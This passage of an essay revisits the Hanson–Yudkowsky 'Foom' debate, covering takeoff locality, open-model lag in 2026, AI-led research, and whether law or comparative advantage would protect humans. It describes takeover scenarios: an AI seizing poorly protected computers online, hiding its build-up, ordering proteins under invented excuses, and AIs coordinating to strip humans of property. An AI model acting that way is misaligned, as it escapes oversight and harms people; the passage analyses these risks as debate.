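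The table shows how often an AI's capability would have to double in each case. Yudkowsky didn't say how long the period before nanotechnology would last, so the times in the table are only examples.

| Total growth | Doublings | Time per doubling over one week | Time per doubling over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders of magnitude | 6.6 | 25 hours | 110 days |
| Six orders of magnitude | 20 | 8.4 hours | 37 days |
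| Twenty orders of magnitude | 66 | 2.5 hours | 11 days |

Yudkowsky's correction makes the growth much easier to believe, but a slower Foom also gives everyone else more time to respond. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible one year into a two-year Foom, the world might have a year to destroy it. Locality at that speed therefore depends heavily on secrecy. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

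Hanson also asked why anyone should expect such growth. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that correcting them would take an AI well past human level. He saw room for at least a thousandfold speedup if he counted the time scientists spend on false leads and silly ideas. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This was a good answer because a list of human flaws shows that better minds are possible, but not how quickly an AI would find the fixes.

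### How Yudkowsky's case changed

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to locality by asking why the most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead of the rest, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Human ancestors did pull further ahead of chimpanzees, but in that case genetic improvements could not cross between the species.

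Yudkowsky then described two extremes. In the most local takeoff, the few leading projects publish little, and their designs are too different for them to trade improvements. The first AI to reach k > 1 does so through an algorithm nobody else has. Its ability then rises so steeply that a seven-day lead is enough for it to shut down or restrict its competitors. In the most global takeoff, many similar AIs get most of their improvements from each other. An AI gains more by selling an innovation to many buyers than by keeping it, much as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers. Projects that fall behind can catch up cheaply, so leads stay small.

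Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local extreme, but his main reason was no longer incompatible designs. He expected an AI's investment in its own intelligence to bring such large returns that the other factors would hardly matter. For example, if a simple trick led to superintelligence in five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds, though he considered this case too extreme to be plausible. The variety of AI designs impressed him "to a lesser degree", and he respected Hanson's argument that it might not last. Open-source chess programs had also sped up progress by making it easier to share algorithms. Together, these points moved him significantly towards thinking that a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

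Yudkowsky returned to the debate in October 2017, after DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero. The program became superhuman at Go after only three days of playing against itself on four of Google's specialised AI chips. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he argued that on Hanson's view a single laboratory shouldn't pull this far ahead, because adapting AI to any field should require many parts from many companies. He also noted that in about two years, without self-improvement, computers had gone from never seriously threatening a professional Go player to far exceeding human ability. If other laboratories couldn't copy the program, he thought the reason was either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas.

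In reply, Hanson treated AlphaGo Zero as one more simple general tool, like those that already let computers sort lists far better than people can. He expected most work in the economy to need complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another would not let its team race ahead of the rest of the world. In March 2016, after earlier progress in computer Go, he had made the related argument that firms often make sudden advances in a single product, such as a Go program. An AI with human-level ability across the whole economy would be more like a nation, which combines the work of many teams and grows much more steadily. He invited his opponents to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI advance in unusually large and general steps. The distinction between products and nations explains why Go alone could not settle the disagreement. It is less useful for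 language models, which are single products with a very wide range of uses.

By 2021 Yudkowsky had changed his view of how fast AI would progress. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a general system could be and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine developers scaling an AI past human level without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had once thought necessary. AI might then stay at interesting levels below superintelligence for a while before any Foom began.

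Yudkowsky regarded all this as further evidence for his side of the debate. It supports his views on how fast AI can improve and how simple its design can be, but it weakens the case for locality. When an AI improves because its developer bought more chips, any company with enough money can improve its own AI the same way.

The revision also changes how his 2008 lists look. Researchers have done most of the work of improving AI, whereas in his nightmare scenario a weak AI improves itself up to human level. Events have therefore followed the researcher-driven future, which he allowed but thought less likely. The match is imperfect, because his conditions for that future ruled out large gains from more hardware without a Foom, and language models have made such gains. Nobody has tested his claim that a self-improving AI would not stall near the level of a very smart human, because no AI has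 got that far by improving itself. Developers' AIs do learn from one another, as in the trading economy he ruled out, but they are general systems rather than narrow specialists.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

No developer is so far ahead that others can't catch up. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The ranking doesn't show how many months apart the two are, but several groups have measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones.

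*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first closed model each open-weight model reached a similar score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places in Artificial Analysis's index, and open-weight models held the next four.

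Benchmark scores can hide differences in usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warned in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods. By their account, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's much-discussed R1 model in early 2025, but by August 2026 the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

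These delays show how quickly abilities spread, but not how rivals acquire them. A rival may read a paper, hire someone who knows the method, distil the leader's model or make the same discovery independently. Developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released, in which case the real leads are longer. Even so, a delay of three or four months is much shorter than one would expect if improvements stayed inside the project that made them.

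### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky could reply that the compounding he had in mind has barely started. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, and added, "We are not there yet." That definition is stricter than Yudkowsky needed. AIs already help to build better AIs, but people are still involved.

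In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research and development work Claude does. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. The company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. One instance of Claude studied how people and AI carried out each type of task, and another rated the AI's part in it. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while humans only supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because Claude also did the rating.

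The rise also bears on whether AIs can do AI theory. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a test in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump once an AI could do AI theory, but so far this ability has arrived one part at a time. Even so, six months is a short time for such a large change in who leads the work.

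Research has not sped up nearly as much. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. An AI can lead many tasks without speeding up research much if the slowest steps remain, such as waiting for computing power to run an experiment.

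If research speeds up greatly, even a short lead could become decisive. By Mozilla's estimates, the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models have a lead of 4.4 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If AI-led research shortened the doubling time to one month and open models stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be about 21. With a doubling time of one week, it would be more than half a million. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead could turn into control over competitors in this way, even if every project used the same design.

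The calculation assumes that the delay stays the same while everything else gets faster. But rivals would have AI researchers too, who could speed up copying as well as invention. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Those rates come from a time when AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, so they can't show whether copying would still keep up once it had.

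## What happens to humans if AIs share their improvements

Yudkowsky's warning did not depend entirely on locality. Late in "Permitted Possibilities, and Locality" he supposed that a varied community of AIs traded knowledge, code and insights, and that each AI got most of its improvements from the others. Even then, he wrote, "The humans are not out of the woods." This fallback argument matters more now than it did in 2008, because AI projects have turned out to learn a great deal from one another.

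### Minds that can't take the upgrade

Yudkowsky called the barriers to sharing improvements between AIs of different designs "large". For ems, which are copies of human brains, he called them "incredibly huge", because nobody has documented how the brain's parts work, the brain did not evolve to be upgraded, and its design suits neurons better than computer chips. For biological humans the barrier was "essentially absolute", since their neurons will fire at most about a hundred times a second whatever the AIs discover. He made one exception, for a benevolent superintelligence with nanotechnology, but anyone who had that would already have won. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology.

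Hanson thought ems would narrow the gap. AIs would have less of a hardware advantage over ems than over biological humans, and developers who modelled AIs on ems could match the AIs' values to human values more reliably. But AI has since advanced a long way without ems.

But people can benefit from a better algorithm without adding it to their own minds. A patient can take a drug that an AI designed, and a shareholder can collect the profits. Because of these barriers, human minds would fall behind, but people wouldn't necessarily end up with nothing. To conclude that they would, Yudkowsky also needed to show that humans would have little to sell and no secure claim to what they owned.

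### What a slow worker can sell

Economists have a standard argument that weaker workers can always find something to sell. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who does every job better than an apprentice. The master still leaves the apprentice to wind the bobbins, because winding them would take time away from weaving. David Ricardo formalised this principle, comparative advantage, in 1817.

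*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates comparative advantage with a person who needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

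Yudkowsky knew this argument, and described comparative advantage as the theorem that unemployment should not exist. He attributed real unemployment to obstacles to dealing with people, such as taxes, regulation and, above all, lack of trust. Employers have to train workers, supervise them and check their work. In the example, trading saves the AI only 10 joules, so if it spends more than that on explaining what it wants and checking the video, it is better off making its own. Even if the person accepted a single hamburger, which is no better for them than working alone, the AI would save only 15 joules.

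Speed makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky thought that no fast AI would spend "a subjective year" explaining an idea to a human who could barely grasp it, and then wait even longer for an answer that was probably wrong. For an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a subjective year is less than nine hours of ordinary time. This objection applies most strongly to intellectual work, and less to physical jobs that need little explanation and have results an AI can easily check, at least until robots can do those jobs more cheaply.

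The argument that comparative advantage will protect humans also assumes that something else already protects their property. The AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one, so if it can take the energy, it gains far more than it would from trade. Yudkowsky made this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), noting that Ricardo's law did not keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrived. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the principle guarantees neither a job for everyone who wants one nor a living wage.

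### Law as protection

Hanson thought that law could do this. In "Wrapping Up", he argued that people cooperate worldwide because fighting destroys the resources they are fighting over, and because property rights and other institutions enforce deals that benefit both sides. Ems would need these institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and exterminating humans would put the institutions at risk. He thought much the same of AIs.

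He also wanted developers to show that they could pay for any harm their AIs did, perhaps through insurance, as he thought pit bull owners should. Insurers who feared a large claim would test for dangerous behaviour and slow development if necessary.

In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson argued that humans might need only a small share of future income. He doubted that future societies would enforce rules that gave most income to a few "ancients", the survivors of an earlier age. But he thought they would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace. Even unproductive ancients would then get a tiny share of future income, which would be plenty to live on because everyone else would be so rich.

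Yudkowsky asked Hanson to describe how a poor majority of AIs would throw out a legal system that favoured the ancients. Hanson said only that he would consider writing a post about it. The question raises a difficulty, because AIs that can cancel large human claims without wrecking their own property law may be able to cancel small ones too. Hanson could answer that taking a tiny share isn't worth the risk.

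Yudkowsky's 2024 essay argues against the related idea that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can afford to.

This is a good answer to arguments that rely only on the AIs' vast wealth, but Hanson relied on ownership as well. In the example, Arnault refuses to give someone $77. He also doesn't rob strangers of that amount, and Hanson argued that AIs would have similar reasons not to rob humans.

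### Could AIs agree to exclude humans?

In the comments under "Wrapping Up", Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AIs could keep their institutions while excluding humans from them. Yudkowsky thought that human economies depend partly on an evolved sense of honour, and pointed to failed states where police stop buses to collect bribes. He thought AIs with no inborn concern for humans would find it "a trivial coordination problem" to write humans out of the system. Hanson replied that exterminating humans while preserving the institutions would be far from easy. He also asked why AIs that nobody had designed to be friendly must be completely selfish.

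Two days later, in "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", Hanson wrote that economists understand quite well how selfish agents can cooperate, and that such agents would need only somewhat more policing. He suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to show that they would keep a promise. Yudkowsky thought such openness would endanger humans, because AIs that could watch all their investments at once and inspect their advisers' source code would have "no trouble coordinating" to cut humans out of their legal systems. He therefore feared even a Foom that wasn't local.

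Yudkowsky is right only if AIs can agree on whose property to take and where to stop. Each AI that joins has to trust the others not to turn on it next. Hanson's argument depends on that trust being hard to establish, and on AIs owning enough to make the risk serious.

Assadi develops Hanson's side in *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. The other forty-nine US states could amend the Constitution and take all private and state property in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would fear for their own property and stop working and investing. He cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921, when industrial output fell by 80%, though the policy was not the only cause because Russia was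 also in a civil war.

Daniel Filan challenged this argument in a podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He said that Alaskans are useful to other Americans and much like them, but AIs could draw a clear line around humans who produce nothing. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs have a reason to oppose any rule that lets others rob the unproductive, because they will be obsolete when better AIs arrive and will then, like the humans, have savings but no useful work.

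Filan doubted that AIs would see themselves this way, because developers may find AIs much easier to upgrade than brains. Yudkowsky's barriers to sharing matter here, because if AIs can adopt each new improvement and humans can't, AIs have less reason to fear obsolescence and less reason to protect those already obsolete.

Filan also imagined an economy in which the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike if the best ones robbed humans. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. Both agreed that nobody knows how hard it will be to protect computers from such sabotage.

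Assadi has a stronger reply to the point about inspecting source code than Hanson had in 2008. Modern AIs are neural networks whose workings are opaque even to themselves, so sharing an AI's weights does not prove what it will do. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it. Yudkowsky's word "trivial" is therefore too strong. Coordination may still be easy among copies of one model, because each copy can predict the others from its own behaviour without reading any code.

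History only partly supports Assadi. He argues that conquerors usually left people some of their property, and that total expropriation mostly happened between groups that shared no legal system, as when British settlers destroyed Tasmanian society. But the Cherokees had treaties with the US government and lost their land anyway. Assadi says this badly hurt the United States, since other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers, but the prospect of that harm did not protect the Cherokees.

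Assadi also concedes that the argument fails if one AI can overpower everyone else, because that AI would not need the existing economy. He gives a 5–10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. Legal protection therefore depends on locality being wrong, so it responds to Yudkowsky's fallback but not to his main argument.

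### Rights that AIs don't yet have

AIs currently own nothing, so they have no property to lose by attacking the legal system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law is likely to trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict would be very harmful. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, so that both sides can profit from a long series of small deals.

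According to Assadi, this proposal assumes that AIs will still want to hire humans, for example to maintain data centres. If so, Yudkowsky's objection about training and mistrust applies to it. Once hiring a human costs more than the work is worth, AIs lose their reason to keep dealing with people. Assadi's own proposal does not need human labour. People could live entirely on income from what they own, provided AIs valued the security of property in general.

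Property rights for AIs also raise the question of why anyone would pay to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings willingly, or could take a share by law. He accepts that if companies could always train AIs this way, humans wouldn't need the protection. But he expects AI values to drift over generations, and wants the legal system in place before that happens.

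### How much time people would have

If a shared Foom were slow, people could change the law or halt development when they saw trouble coming. Yudkowsky warned against counting on this, using the example of a plutonium sphere that doubles its output in a tenth of a second. At a k of 1.0006, each generation of neutrons is 0.06% larger than the last, so doubling takes about 1,156 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). For that to happen in a tenth of a second, each generation must last about 87 microseconds, which is typical of a reactor in which graphite or water slows the neutrons. In a bare plutonium sphere, a generation lasts a few billionths of a second, so the output would double much faster.

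The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, and each generation of neutrons took about a tenth of a second on average. Most of the neutrons appeared almost at once, but under 1% came from the fragments of split atoms seconds or minutes later. The reaction could not grow without these late neutrons, which gave Fermi's team time to control it. A prompt-critical reaction can grow without them.

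AI research has slow steps too, such as experiments that take weeks and human decisions. 1,156 rounds of improvement would take 96 years at one a month, but 48 days at one an hour. So progress could be much faster with no change in k if AI research no longer depended on its slowest steps. We can't infer from the analogy that this will happen. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers already run much faster than human thought, but a round of improvement may also require new chips or physical experiments.

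*Hard Takeoff* describes another way people could lose their advance warning. An AI calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years, so it takes over poorly protected computers across the internet, or rents computers in large numbers. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast. That would still cut fifty years to five, and each later improvement would run on all the new hardware and be more likely to lead to others. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the reaction sustains itself.

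Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone would notice an AI building equipment. Hanson argued that secrecy would be harder if the AI had to buy parts from outside. Yudkowsky thought it could order proteins from ordinary laboratories and invent a convincing excuse. In their exchange about a two-year Foom, Yudkowsky again relied on secrecy and reminded Hanson that they were "still talking about a local foom".

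If the Foom were shared, secrecy would be much less of a problem, because an economy of AIs would be visible. But there would be no single machine to destroy, and many people would be making money from the growth. They might also not recognise it as a Foom. Yudkowsky granted that growth might look like an ordinary exponential over short periods, because investment would keep moving to wherever it earned the most.

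Hanson still expected a slow transition in a 2024 debate. He said that AI might need a century to reach human-level generality, and that people might still do some jobs better than AIs in 2100. He also expected the world to grow together, because small parts of it rarely outgrow the rest for long. His opponent answered that apes and horses live in the same world but have not shared in human growth. Hanson's timetable would give governments decades to decide what AIs may own, but AI has advanced so quickly since 2024 that they would be unwise to rely on that timetable.
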